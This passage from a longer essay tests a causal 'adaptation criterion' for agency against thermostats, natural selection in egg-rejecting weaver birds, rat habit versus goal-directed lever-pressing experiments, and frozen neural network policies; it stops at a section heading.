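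Bennett also disagreed with Dennett about whether a machine's origins matter. By Bennett's account, Dennett held that one can ascribe desires to a machine only because of what its owners want it for. Bennett replied that what matters is how a thing behaves, and would behave, in actual and possible environments, and that how it came to be that way is a separate question. His reply supports testing the thermostat on its own, without its designers.

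### Behaving as if

Simon McGregor, Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and their colleagues have tried to turn Dennett's idea into mathematics, in their work on what they call "as-if agency". They note that some writers class thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others insist that these things only behave like agents. They take no side, and aim to say exactly in what sense even a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent, whether or not it lacks something that a true agent needs.

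In their version, an observer imagines an environment and a goal, and may treat the system as pursuing that goal if its behaviour would be the best possible for achieving it in that environment. The same system can be described by its goals and by its mechanism, so the two descriptions do not compete the way Orseau and colleagues' agents and devices do.

The imagined environment need not resemble the real one. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, define when a machine whose internal states are known can be interpreted as solving a POMDP, a decision problem in which the decision-maker sees only part of the situation. The observer assigns a belief to each internal state, then checks that the new state after each input corresponds to the belief Bayes' rule would produce from the old one, and that the machine's output is the best action given its belief and its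 goal.

An ordinary thermostat can meet both conditions. One position of its metal strip can stand for certainty that the room is below 20 degrees, and the other for certainty that it is not. The goal can be a warm room without wasted heating, and the imagined heater can be one that usually, but not always, warms a cold room. Each reading then leads to the right belief, and each belief to the best action. When the electrician rewires the real heater, nothing inside the thermostat changes, so the interpretation fits as well as before. Biehl and Virgo stress that beliefs and goals only have to be consistent and may be wrong about the world. On this account, the thermostat is still just as much an agent after the rewiring, but it has a mistaken idea of its heater. Even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as acting.

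A thermostat can be interpreted as a good Bayesian even if it learns nothing from a winter of falling temperatures. The imagined environment contains nothing to learn about the heater, so every cold reading is just bad luck. If the observer adds the heater's direction as an unknown, this interpretation fails, because a Bayesian would update its belief about the direction and the metal strip has no spare position to record the change. The controller with two wires can record it because it stores which wire it is using, and with a simple enough model of the pump, the observer can interpret it as learning.

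Another of the group's results also shows that the beliefs attributed to a system can be far from an onlooker's. McGregor and colleagues define success as reaching the goal at least once. They prove that one can always treat an optimal system as updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule, provided that it also updates as if it had just failed, even when it has succeeded. Likewise, someone who needs only one winning lottery ticket can plan every further purchase as if the earlier tickets had lost, because if one of them won, the later ones don't matter.

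Biehl and Virgo note that their method, unlike the adaptation criterion, takes no account of how a machine came into being. A designed thermostat and a scrap of metal that happened to work the same way would get the same interpretation.

The more basic disagreement is over whether agents form a separate class. McGregor and colleagues doubted this in their criticism of the Bayesian test, and the rewired heater would not change their minds. Their observer already knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The rewiring affects the thermostat only through its readings, so the observer would learn nothing new from the experiment. Kenton and colleagues change the real world and check whether the policy changes too, whereas the as-if researchers keep the policy fixed and look for an imagined world in which it is the best one. Since they can imagine any world, they always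 find one.

The adaptation criterion therefore accepts an interpretation only if the picture of the world it attributes to a system changes when the world does. McGregor and colleagues are right that no experiment can force an observer to accept this restriction. The criterion still separates the two controllers, and the difference between them does not depend on anybody's interpretation, since an hour after the electrician swaps the wires, one room is at 20.3 degrees and the other is at 5.7.

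## Natural selection and the reflex: whether evolution is the agent

Someone who touches a hot pan pulls the hand away before feeling any pain, because the signal that moves the hand travels only to the spinal cord and back. In a forum comment, Ryan Carey doubted that anyone can tell a physical system's policy from the rest of it, and asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt replied that in a different kind of world, evolution would have given people a different reflex, and that the one they have therefore "reflects an agentic decision by evolution". He compared the reflex to a thermostat, which in his view inherits its agency from its designers.

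Comparing a reflex to a thermostat is not quite fair, because a reflex has no designers who pass the adaptation test on their own, as a thermostat does. If a reflex inherits agency, it must do so from natural selection, the process by which inherited traits spread because their bearers leave more offspring. A critic can treat this as a counterexample, because a definition that counts a process with no mind, body or plans as an agent seems too broad.

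Carey also asked about an ant that fights to save its queen, and Everitt gave the same answer. But he added that he would like to work out a notion of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and do not just inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. He thought a human would qualify, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably would not quite qualify. He called these thoughts half-developed.

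Suppose a prankster rigs the stove so that pulling a hand back from a hot pan tips boiling water onto the cook's feet. After one scalding, the cook will try to resist the reflex and may succeed, as people often do when they carry a hot dish to the table. The spinal cord will keep sending the same signal. Only the cook adapts to the changed consequences, so only the cook is a proper agent. To find out whether anything else adapted to produce the reflex, we would have to look at the cook's ancestors.

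### Putting a lineage through the test

Cuckoo hosts are one example. A cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest and leaves that bird to raise the chick, and some hosts throw out eggs that do not look like their own. The candidate decision is what a female host does with a strange egg, and the candidate goal is how many of her daughters survive to breed. The decision affects the goal by changing whether a cuckoo hatches in her nest. The policy belongs to the population rather than to any one bird, and it is the share of females that inherit a rule to throw strange eggs out and the share that inherit a rule to keep them. Each round of the test is one generation, and the mechanism intervention is to permanently remove all the cuckoos or introduce them.

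Some invented numbers show how long the experimenter might have to wait. Suppose cuckoos lay in 10% of nests, and a female that keeps the cuckoo's egg loses her whole brood. A female that throws out strange eggs never loses her brood to a cuckoo, but she wrecks one brood in a hundred by mistake, whether or not a cuckoo has visited. Daughters inherit their mother's behavior. Throwers raise 0.99 broods for every 0.90 that keepers raise, so the ratio of throwers to keepers grows by 10% each generation. Throwers go from 1% of the females to 99% in about 96 generations.

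Without cuckoos the ratio shrinks by only 1% in each generation. After 100 generations about 97% of the females would still throw out strange eggs, and it would take more than 900 generations for that share to fall to 1%. An experimenter who came back after a century or two could easily report that the lineage does not respond to consequences. If throwers made mistakes only when they had a strange egg to throw out, the rule would do no harm on an island without cuckoos, and selection would never remove it. The same problem arises with Mr Jones, whose grass stays green whatever he does. A better test would introduce a parasite that destroyed the nests of females that threw out its eggs, because accepting the eggs would then be the better rule.

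To find out what the lineage adapts for, the experimenter would cut variables off from their effects, as she did with the mouse. If she arranged for every female to leave the same number of breeding daughters, whatever happened in her nest, the mix of rules would change at random and no longer respond to the cuckoos. Reproduction therefore looks like the goal, and keeping cuckoos out looks like a means. But she can't cut reproduction off from its further effects, because the lineage adapts only through the number of daughters each female leaves. The mouse doesn't raise this problem, since it could in principle learn where the cheese is by watching another mouse.

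### Village weavers without cuckoos

People have unintentionally run something like this experiment. The village weaver, an African bird, shares its range with the diederik cuckoo, which lays eggs that mimic the weaver's. Each female weaver lays eggs of one colour and spot pattern, and these vary so much between females that a female can recognise an egg that is not hers. More than two centuries ago people took weavers from West Africa to the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, and in 1886 they took others from southern Africa to Mauritius. Neither island has a cuckoo that mimics weaver eggs.

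*The decline of an adaptation* (Cruz and Wiley 1989) reported that weavers on Hispaniola accepted foreign eggs, even ones quite unlike their own, and suggested that the birds might have lost some of their ability to reject them. *Persistence of Egg Recognition in the Absence of Cuckoo Brood Parasitism* (Lahti 2006) tested this in two island populations and in the two regions they came from. Lahti replaced one egg with a foreign weaver's egg in each of nearly 400 nests and usually came back two days later to check whether it was still there. He estimated a weaver generation at about 1.9 years. The table shows how often females rejected local eggs that differed from their own.

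| Population | Generations without the cuckoo | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | none | 65% of 42 eggs |
| Mauritius | about 60 | 55% of 32 eggs |
| The Gambia | none | 55% of 38 eggs |
| Hispaniola | more than 100 | 15% of 20 eggs |

The difference between South Africa and Mauritius could easily be chance, but the difference between the Gambia and Hispaniola probably is not. So far it looks as if the lineage on Hispaniola responded to the absence of cuckoos by giving up a useless habit.

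However, the eggs had changed too. In a companion study, Lahti found that on both islands a female's own eggs now vary more and the eggs of different females vary less. A foreign egg is therefore harder to recognise on Hispaniola than in the Gambia. To correct for this, he took South African eggs to Mauritius and painted 71 eggs for use on Hispaniola, many in colours that are common in Africa but rare or absent on the island. He also compared each foreign egg with the most similar egg in the clutch. For a given difference in appearance, island and African females did not differ significantly in how often they rejected an egg. His samples could have missed a small decline, but the birds had not simply lost the ability to reject foreign eggs. If anything, island females lost fewer of their own eggs in the process. Among nests where the female rejected the foreign egg, she also lost one of her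 own in 3 of 48 on Hispaniola, compared with 13 of 32 in the Gambia.

Females on Hispaniola reject fewer eggs because fewer eggs look strange, and their rule for judging them seems to be the same as it was in Africa. The lower rejection rate alone does not show that the rule changed, just as a change in how long a heater runs does not show that its thermostat was reset.

A disagreement about the same birds shows how easily a change of method can be mistaken for a change of rule. *Egg rejection behavior in a population exposed to parasitism* recounts that the shiny cowbird, which also lays in other birds' nests, reached Hispaniola in the 1970s. In 1999 Robert and Sorci reported that weavers there rejected 67.5% of eggs that differed from their own in both colour and spotting, and took this as a sign that the cowbirds had rapidly brought back egg rejection. Lahti approximated both methods with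 his own data from the island and got rejection rates of 15% by Cruz and Wiley's older method and 64% by Robert and Sorci's, so the apparent recovery may have come from the change of method.

He offers two reasons why the eggs changed and the rule did not. Every egg has a colour, so selection acts on the colour every time a female lays, but a female with no foreign egg in her nest never uses her ability to reject one. The ability may also depend on parts of the brain that do other jobs, in which case selection for those jobs would preserve it.

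It is harder to say whether the eggs changed because the cuckoos had gone. The adaptation criterion does not require the new eggs to be better than the old ones. If cuckoos kept African eggs distinctive, and island eggs became less distinctive by chance without them, the policy still depended on the cuckoos. But moving the birds changed more than their exposure to cuckoos. Lahti (2008), in *Population Differentiation and Rapid Evolution of Egg Color*, found that both island populations had evolved a more intense blue-green than their African sources, and suggested that the eggs had adapted to sunlight. The few birds carried to an island would also have brought only some of the egg colours found at home. This kind of chance seems unlikely to fully explain the change in another cuckoo host, the leiothrix, which people released in Hawaii several times between 1911 and 1937 and which now numbers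 in the tens of thousands. Its egg colour variation also changed while its rejection of foreign eggs did not, according to *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes*.

The weavers provide fairly good evidence that a lineage's eggs change in response to their consequences, but no evidence that its rule for rejecting eggs does. However, there was little selection pressure on the islands for that rule to change.

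### Dennett's vending machine

Even if a lineage can adapt, one can still ask whether its members' purposes really come from selection. Dennett thinks they do, including for people. He imagines a soft-drink machine, built in the United States, that accepts quarters. The Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, size and metal, so the machine cannot tell them from quarters. In the United States, accepting a balboa is a mistake. The machine is then shipped to Panama with its mechanism unchanged. If the local franchise holder picked it because it detects balboas, it correctly identifies the first balboa inserted, and accepting a quarter is now a mistake. If it arrived by accident, accepting the first balboa does not yet count as identifying one, and the machine gets its new purpose only when someone notices that it is useful.

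Few people object to this conclusion about a vending machine. Dennett applies it to organisms, with natural selection in place of the franchise holder. Selection favored hearts because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make. He describes the process as "exquisitely sensitive to rationales", although no part of it represents a rationale.

He offers a thought experiment to those who reply that inherited purposes are not real. A person who wants to see the year 2401 builds a robot to guard the capsule in which she will be frozen. The robot must find energy, avoid danger, make plans and form alliances with other robots, and it may end up pursuing projects that harm her. All its purposes derive from hers. But if Richard Dawkins is right that organisms are survival machines for their genes, people are in the robot's position, and anyone who denies that the robot has real purposes should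 also deny that people do.

The argument is a good reason not to dismiss a system because its purposes came from somewhere else, but it does not show that the source was an agent. The robot and the vending machine both got their purposes from others, but the robot changes its plans when its surroundings change, while the machine would go on accepting the same coins if Panama started minting heavier ones. Everitt's notion of a proper agent distinguishes the two, but it does not settle whether natural selection is an agent.

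The move to Panama also raises a difficulty for inherited agency. The criterion allows the modeller to include the creation process, which for a machine fresh from the factory clearly means its American makers. After the move, the franchise holder would replace the machine if the coins changed, but did not make it. The machine's inherited agency then depends on who can currently replace it, which seems to be a fact about its owners.

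### No foresight, and nothing learned

One objection to counting selection as an agent is that it cannot look ahead. Dennett agrees that selection has no foresight, and says that genes "could not be more stupid". Garrabrant's agent has a model of the consequence before it acts, whereas in a lineage a bad rule becomes rarer because females with it leave fewer daughters.

A lineage's lack of foresight does not distinguish it from the mouse on the ice, at least in the repeated version of the test, where the mouse may learn only from past trials. Someone who excludes lineages for this reason must also exclude any mouse that learns purely by trial and error. Accepting that would give a different definition, closer to Ngo's, which requires planning. Kenton and colleagues wanted a test that someone could apply to a bacterium without a theory of minds, and it is hard to see how such a test could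 include trial-and-error learning but exclude natural selection.

A better complaint concerns who the agent is. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha distinguishes treating the organism as the agent, with the goal of leaving descendants, from treating natural selection as the agent, a "Mother Nature" who chooses among designs. People tend to confuse the two. Biologists often explain behaviour by an organism's own capacity to react to changes in goal-driven ways. In *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, Desmond and Huneman ask whether that capacity is real or a useful fiction in organisms without a nervous system, such as bacteria and plants.

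By the adaptation criterion, if a female weaver is the agent, she should become more cautious after throwing out one of her own eggs along with a foreign one. If evolution is the agent, each female may go on making the same mistake all her life while the rule behind it slowly becomes rarer. In 22 of 146 nests where the female rejected the foreign egg, she also lost one of her own, but Lahti used each nest only once, so his study does not show whether any bird learned from the loss.

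Even then, "natural selection" seems to be the wrong name for the agent. When a mouse learns where the cheese is, people call the mouse the agent, and learning is how it adapts. By the same reasoning, the agent would be the lineage of weavers, and selection would be how it adapts. Everitt's phrase "decision by evolution" obscures this and adds to the strangeness of his claim. A lineage is at least a thing, with members and a history, though it is an odd agent, since it has no single body.

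The philosopher Fred Dretske would not count the lineage as the agent either. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) sets out Dretske's conditions for an action. Some internal state of the system must correlate with a feature of the environment, the system must learn to behave in a certain way when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. A bird that tries red pellets, likes them and comes to peck at them selectively meets all three conditions. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have some internal state that tracks the season, but it fails the other two conditions because no individual plant learned to change colour in response to that state.

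Dennett asked why learning should have this privilege over evolution and design. Butlin considers the reply that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents, but finds it unsatisfying as it stands, because whether they are agents is the point in dispute. He adds that one might require agents to have some independence from the information that went into making them, but he does not pursue this. He accepts Dretske's requirement for the sake of his own argument.

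A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest before it has had a chance to learn anything. Dretske accepted that no belief or desire explains this, a conclusion many people would resist, because on his account beliefs and desires explain only behaviour that an individual has acquired. Dennett thought the act still served a purpose for the cuckoo, whether or not the chick had any idea of it. Jerry Fodor raised a different problem. Dretske needs a line between the period in which a creature is still learning what a signal means and the period in which it can get the meaning wrong, and Fodor questioned whether anything marks the end of learning. Kenton and colleagues need a similar line, since they measure a policy only after it has settled, but for them it is a practical decision about when to start measuring.

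Dretske's condition is close to Everitt's notion of a proper agent, but Dretske asks whether a creature learned its behaviour, and Everitt asks whether it can still adapt. A bird that learned about red pellets as a chick and then lost all ability to learn would still perform actions by Dretske's standard, but would no longer be a proper agent. The weavers probably fall between the two standards. A female can reject a strange egg even when none of her own is left in the nest to compare it with, so she must have some record of what hers look like. If she learned this from her first clutch, evolution supplied the rule "throw out what isn't yours" and she learned which eggs it applied to.

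### Whether degrees help

MacDermott and colleagues, writing after the preprint, treat adaptation as a matter of degree, which might seem to remove the problem. They propose measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts by comparing its performance with and without the change. One common measure of performance is worst-case regret, the largest shortfall from the best possible result. Robustness is the range of environmental changes a system can handle, and retargetability is the range of goal changes it can handle.

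A lineage does well on some of these measures and badly on others. In the invented example, suppose cuckoos return to a population in which 99% of the females keep every egg. The average female raises about 9% fewer broods than she would under the better rule, and closing half of that gap takes 48 generations, about 90 years for a weaver. A person who kept hens would deal with the problem in a week. But over time, lineages have adapted to a very wide range of changes, including cold, drought, poison and new predators, often when no individual could.

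Whether a lineage counts as retargetable depends on what we label as its goal. A breeder who lets only white-egg layers reproduce will eventually get a population that lays white eggs, provided that some birds already lay them. One modeller may report that the breeder gave the lineage a new goal. Another may say of the same birds that the lineage's goal was always to reproduce, and that the breeder changed only the way to achieve it.

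MacDermott and colleagues also borrow a scale from Dennett, who classifies creatures by how they adapt. Darwinian creatures adapt through evolution, Skinnerian ones through experience, Popperian ones through planning, and Gregorian ones through learning from others. A Skinnerian weaver would stop throwing out eggs after losing a few of its own. A Popperian one would foresee the loss, and a Gregorian one would learn from its neighbours.

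The scale has a break after its first step, although it seems continuous. Skinnerian, Popperian and Gregorian creatures do their own adapting, but only the lineage of a purely Darwinian creature adapts. Even if the lineage adapted a thousand times faster, each bird in it would keep the rule it hatched with until it died. Treating agency as a matter of degree therefore helps with the question of whether a lineage is an agent, since one can describe the lineage as slow, with a wide range and no foresight, and leave others to decide whether to call it an agent. It does not help with the reflex or the ant, where the dispute is over whose adaptation it is.

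Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, would say that this dispute cannot be settled until someone chooses a frame. They argue that whether a system has agency depends on where one draws its boundary, what one treats as the source of its actions, which goals one considers meaningful, and which changes in behaviour one counts as adaptation. They call these choices arbitrary, and admit that their argument is philosophical and not a proof. Their point about boundaries fits the weavers well, because the rule for rejecting eggs is fixed within one female but can change within the population.

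"Arbitrary" is probably too strong, though, because the birds determine the result once the modeller has chosen a boundary and a period of time, and some choices suit a given purpose better than others. The individual is the better choice for predicting whether weavers will cope with cuckoos next spring, and the lineage is better for planning for the next two centuries. If the government of Mauritius announced that it would release diederik cuckoos in a year, farmers who kept weavers could put nets over their aviaries before the first cuckoo arrived, but the wild population could begin to adapt only after cuckoos had started to ruin its nests.

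## A rat at a lever: the same test in animal psychology

Lahti tested each weaver's nest only once, so his study could not show whether an individual bird changes its behavior when the consequences change. Psychologists have studied that question in rats for more than forty years. In the usual set-up, a hungry rat in a small chamber presses a lever and a food pellet drops into a tray.

The rat may press the lever because it expects a pellet and wants one, which psychologists call goal-directed action. Or it may press out of what they call habit, because earlier pellets strengthened a connection between seeing the lever and pressing it, so that the lever now triggers pressing whether or not the rat wants food. While the food keeps coming and the rat keeps liking it, the two explanations predict much the same pressing, so an observer who can only watch can't tell which is true, as with the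 mouse that always went right.

*Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) describes the definition of goal-directed action that researchers have found most useful over roughly the last twenty years. An action is goal-directed if it responds both to changes in how it leads to its consequences and to changes in what those consequences are worth to the animal. Researchers test these two conditions in separate experiments.

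### Spoiling the food

Outcome devaluation means making the food unattractive after training. Adams and Dickinson first reported its effect in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then made some rats ill after eating the food they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free food. Illness after eating a food puts rats off it very effectively. When the lever came back, the rats that had been put off the food they had worked for pressed it less than the others did.

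The free food rules out the possibility that rats pressed less because they felt unwell or had come to dislike the chamber, since both groups had been ill.

During this last test the lever delivers nothing. Suppose a rat runs purely on habit, and each press weakens the habit by 2% if nothing follows and by 10% if a disgusting pellet follows. If the lever still delivered pellets, thirty presses would reduce the habit to 4% of its old strength. The experimenter would see a rat that had stopped working for food it disliked, and might well call it goal-directed. With no pellets, thirty presses reduce the habit to 55%, whether or not the rat still likes the food. A difference between the groups therefore cannot come from anything the food taught them during the test. The rats that press less have never pressed the lever and received a pellet they disliked, so they must be combining two things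 they learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now horrible.

Experimenters can also compare a rat with itself. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical design in which a rat learns to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution, and is then given as much of one of them as it wants. If the rat fills up on pellets and then neglects the lever but keeps pulling the chain, general sluggishness cannot explain the difference.

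### Adapting without further training

The unrewarded test separates two abilities that the repeated version of the adaptation criterion counts as one. In the repeated version, an experimenter makes a lasting change, waits until the behaviour has settled, and looks for a difference. A rat with nothing but a habit would pass. Each time it pressed the lever, ate the pellet and found it disgusting, it would press a little less, and after some dozens of rounds it would settle on a different rule because the food had changed. The same rat would fail the unrewarded test, because its behaviour changes only after it has repeatedly pressed the lever and eaten the disgusting pellet.

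People show the same contrast. Someone who hears that a restaurant's fish has been making customers ill can stop ordering it that evening, while someone else may keep ordering it until he has been ill a few times himself. Both end up avoiding the fish, so an observer a year later could not tell them apart.

"Would adapt" can mean that a system would change its behaviour using what it has already learned, or that it would change if it were trained again. The difference is harder to see in a living rat, which can keep learning, than in a neural network that engineers have finished training. The first meaning is stronger, and it is closer to the "knew" in Kenton and colleagues' informal statement, since a rat that has been sick after eating sugar pellets knows something about them before it next sees the lever.

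A rat can fail the unrewarded test for reasons unrelated to habit. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, give the example of rats that press as much for sugar solution when thirsty as when hungry, although a researcher might expect the change to affect how much they want it. These rats may still be pressing for the sake of the solution. Dickinson and Dawson found in the late 1980s that shifting rats from hunger to thirst does alter their pressing, but only if they have already had a chance to consume the solution and the pellets while thirsty. Similarly, rats trained when hungry press just as much when they are fairly full, unless they have previously eaten the pellets in that state. A rat apparently cannot work out that a pellet will be less attractive on a full stomach, and has to learn this by eating one.

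An experimenter who wants to give a rat a fair chance to adapt must therefore make sure it has learned the food's new value. She can do this in a cage without a lever, so the rat still gets no new practice at pressing.

### A lever that makes no difference

Contingency degradation changes the effect of pressing a lever while keeping the food the same. Suppose a rat used to get a pellet with probability 0.2 in each ten-second interval in which it pressed the lever, and nothing in intervals without a press. The experimenter now also delivers pellets with probability 0.2 in intervals without a press, so pressing no longer affects how much food the rat gets. According to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, the animal then presses less in the typical experiment.

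A simple habit ought to survive the free pellets, because pellets still follow presses as often as before. However, the rat can only discover the change at the lever, so it adapts through further experience of pressing, and this test lacks the clean separation that the unrewarded test provides. The free pellets also fill the rat up, which could by itself reduce its pressing.

The change also gives the rat only a weak reason to stop, since stopping only saves effort. The mouse was in this position when the ice sent it either way with equal probability. *The three principles of action* mentions a harsher version, which psychologists call an omission schedule, in which pressing the lever stops the delivery of food. This corresponds to ice that usually sends the mouse to the side it was trying to avoid. An animal that understands its situation then has a strong reason to do the opposite of what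 it learned.

### Heyes and Dickinson's two requirements

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned the two experiments into a test of whether animals act on beliefs and desires. People commonly say that a rat pulls a lever because it believes food will follow and because it is hungry, as Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) note in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*. Heyes and Dickinson accepted such an explanation only where experiments show that the action comes from a belief about what it causes, combined rationally with a desire for the result. *GOALIATH*, a more recent theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls these two conditions the belief criterion and the desire criterion, though it describes even these as a little theory-laden.

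Contingency degradation tests an animal's belief about what its action causes, and devaluation tests its desire for the result. Goal-directed action requires both, and either can fail without the other. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* applies this distinction to psychiatric patients, who may have difficulty learning what their actions cause, valuing the results, or combining the two.

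The mouse model has counterparts to both manipulations. The mouse's choice leads to a position, and the position leads to cheese, as the rat's press leads to a pellet and the pellet to a pleasant meal. Making the ice more slippery changes where the mouse's choice leads, as contingency degradation changes what a press leads to. Moving the cheese makes the right-hand square worth less to the mouse, as illness makes a pellet worth less to the rat.

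The match is imperfect because Kenton and colleagues stipulate that the cheese is worth 1. If someone made the mouse ill after every piece of cheese, its behaviour would change even though the ice and the position of the cheese stayed the same. The modeller would need a fourth variable for how the mouse feels after eating, which would become the goal, and the cheese would become a means to it. Heyes and Dickinson would say that the illness had changed the mouse's desire for cheese, but in the larger graph the mouse wants the same thing as before and has learned something about cheese.

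*The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* sets a more demanding standard than the adaptation criterion. The animal must know what its actions cause and guide them by an internal representation of the result it wants, and the paper treats such action as an expression of agency. The adaptation criterion doesn't require anything particular inside the system, so a lineage of weavers could be a candidate.

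### The pigeon that kept changing its mind

Heyes and Dickinson discuss a pigeon that seems at first to adapt very well. A small visual signal had regularly come before food, and the pigeon had started pecking at it, as pigeons do. The experimenter then introduced an omission schedule, in which pecking at the signal cancelled the food. After a while the pecking died away, but then the food came back, and so did the pecking. The bird went through this cycle twice in forty trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say that animals will often repeat it indefinitely.

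Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had objected to the 1990 paper, arguing that an animal on such a schedule may still reasonably believe that approaching food is the way to get it. The chicks in one experiment kept approaching a food bowl under an omission schedule, but they still succeeded about 30% of the time, which might be enough to sustain the belief. The reply is that the pigeon starts pecking again after the trials on which it held back and got fed, which should have taught it to hold back.

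An experimenter who stopped watching after the first decline would report that the pigeon had adapted to changed consequences. To check, she can disconnect pecking from its effects, as she did with the mouse, so that food comes or stays away whatever the bird does. The pigeon will peck when the signal predicts food and stop when it does not. Its rule still responds to the food even when pecking has no influence on it, so the arrow is not terminal and the pecking is not a decision. The causal procedure and the psychologists' test agree in this case.

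Allen and Bekoff also thought that the tests took too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. Pecking at things that predict food is presumably an excellent rule for a wild pigeon. Heyes and Dickinson answer that the relevant rationality belongs to the individual's psychological processes, and that evolution makes it harder to detect. Behaviour that natural selection has fitted to its usual conditions will look sensible in them even if no belief lies behind it. So the experimenter has to create an arrangement that the species has not met, such as one in which a bird loses food by pecking the signal that predicts it.

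Heyes and Dickinson also wanted a way to rule out wishes as an explanation of behaviour. People readily explain a pet's behaviour by its wishes, and it is easy to do the same with a sunflower turning towards the sun or a mimosa folding its leaves at a touch. They thought that such explanations have a "sticky staying power", and that nobody should take them literally until someone can specify when they fail. They admitted that no single experiment can settle a case, because a negative result may only mean that the experimenter changed the wrong thing, as with the thirsty rats. The same caution seems right for the adaptation criterion, which is more useful for ruling cases out than for ruling them in. Even then, one failure should prompt a second experiment.

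### One rat, two verdicts

In 1982 Adams reported that the effect of devaluation depends on how much training the rats have had. After more extensive training, rats that no longer liked the food pressed the lever as much as rats that still did. If training is the only difference, the same rat should pass the test early on and fail it later, while pressing the same lever for the same food. Dickinson concluded in 1985 that the same activity can be an action or a habit, depending on the training behind it.

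He suggested that what mattered was whether the animal still experienced a connection between how much it pressed and how much it got, not the number of presses in itself. A well-practised rat presses at such a steady rate that it never finds out what pressing less would do. The connection can also be weak from the start, depending on the reward schedule. If a lever delivers a pellet on every twentieth press, a rat that presses 10 times a minute gets one pellet every two minutes, and a rat that presses 40 times a minute gets two pellets every minute. But if a lever makes a pellet available about once a minute and releases it at the next press, both rats get a little less than one pellet a minute. Dickinson noted that even brief training favours habits when pressing rate and reward rate are only weakly related in this way.

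On this account, the test result applies only to one behaviour at one stage of training. The overtrained rat can still pursue goals, and would presumably still refuse the spoiled pellets if someone put them in its dish.

Even in rats the evidence was more mixed than this suggests. Colwill and Rescorla reported in 1985 that responding stayed sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. In experiments from the 1990s, overtrained rats kept pressing when they were no longer hungry, but because of their long experience of eating the pellets while hungry, not because of their extra practice at the lever. Their pressing did change when they had more chances to eat the pellets while less hungry.

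An unexpected change of reward can also undo a habit. In one set of experiments, rats first received training that normally produces habits. Then, for a single session, the lever delivered grain pellets to rats used to sucrose, or sucrose to rats used to grain. When the experimenters later put rats off their food by making them ill, the rats once again pressed less. One session seems too little for them to have learned from scratch what the lever was for, so they had probably known all along and had stopped using the knowledge.

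Studies of brain damage support the same conclusion. Rats with damage to one area at the front of the brain ignore devaluation even after limited training, while rats with damage to a nearby area stay sensitive to it after extended training. Rats seem to have two ways of controlling the lever, and practice changes which one they use. The adaptation test detects the one in use at the time, so an experimenter who wants to know what a rat is capable of has to try to get it to use the other one too.

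### Looking for habits in people

Researchers have had difficulty showing that practice turns people's actions into habits. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues tried five times in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) and failed each time. An earlier study by Tricomi and colleagues had found that people became less sensitive to devaluation after long training, but several attempts to repeat it found no effect of the amount of training. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (2019) found that a fivefold increase in training also made no difference in a task where people had to avoid something unpleasant, though all the training took place in a single session.

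Some of these studies found that people kept responding for a devalued food however little they had trained. Some researchers suggest that people form habits so quickly that even the group with the least training is already as habitual as it will get. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) argues instead that many of these people were never acting out of habit. The usual way to devalue a snack is to have people eat a lot of it, but an experimenter cannot force them to, some are embarrassed to overeat in front of strangers, and some are unsure what the task is about. The study avoided these problems by using money as the reward, and again found that the length of training made no difference. Its explanation is attractive because someone who still wants the crisps a little has a reason to keep pressing. Counting that as a habit is the same mistake as expecting Mr Jones to stop watering grass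 that does well either way.

Testing for habits by degrading the contingency instead of devaluing the outcome did not help. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports no sign of habits after three days of training and concludes that the test is not sensitive enough. Studies of response times give some independent support for this, since they suggest that habits can form within three days. But the argument could easily become circular, because researchers can explain away every failure to find habits, just as Heyes and Dickinson worried that people would explain away every negative result about goals.

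Some experiments have succeeded in inducing habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) moved the experiment from the laboratory to a phone game and found that longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who got the most practice and the most rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that repetition alone turns actions into habits.

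*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports that extra training made people respond less flexibly within a single session of about an hour. The researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one experiment. A small penalty for wrong answers reduced exclusions to about 30% in the next experiment, but it also made the effect of extra training slightly less reliable. The researchers have not yet checked whether the task predicts habits in daily life.

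## A network frozen after training: where the adaptation happens

A rat that presses a lever out of habit can still learn, so its behaviour may change if an experimenter waits long enough. Engineers usually stop a neural network from learning before they put it to use. In reinforcement learning, they let the network act, reward it for good results, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) to make the rewarded actions more likely. Once the network does well enough, they stop adjusting the weights. It then has a frozen policy, which means it will respond to the same input in the same way, or with the same probabilities, however bad the results are.

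Kenton and colleagues note that most such systems would follow a different policy only if engineers retrained them in a different environment. They therefore count the training process as an agent under the adaptation criterion, but generally not the policy it produces. Suppose a network has learned a video game in which pressing "right" moves its character to the right, and someone then reverses the controls. If the network responds only to the current picture, it will press "right" until the character is up against the left-hand wall, and it will do the same a thousand games later. If engineers retrain it with the controls reversed, it will learn to press "left". The frozen network is like the thermostat after the electrician's visit, and the training process is like the thermostat's designers.

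### A coin at the end of the level

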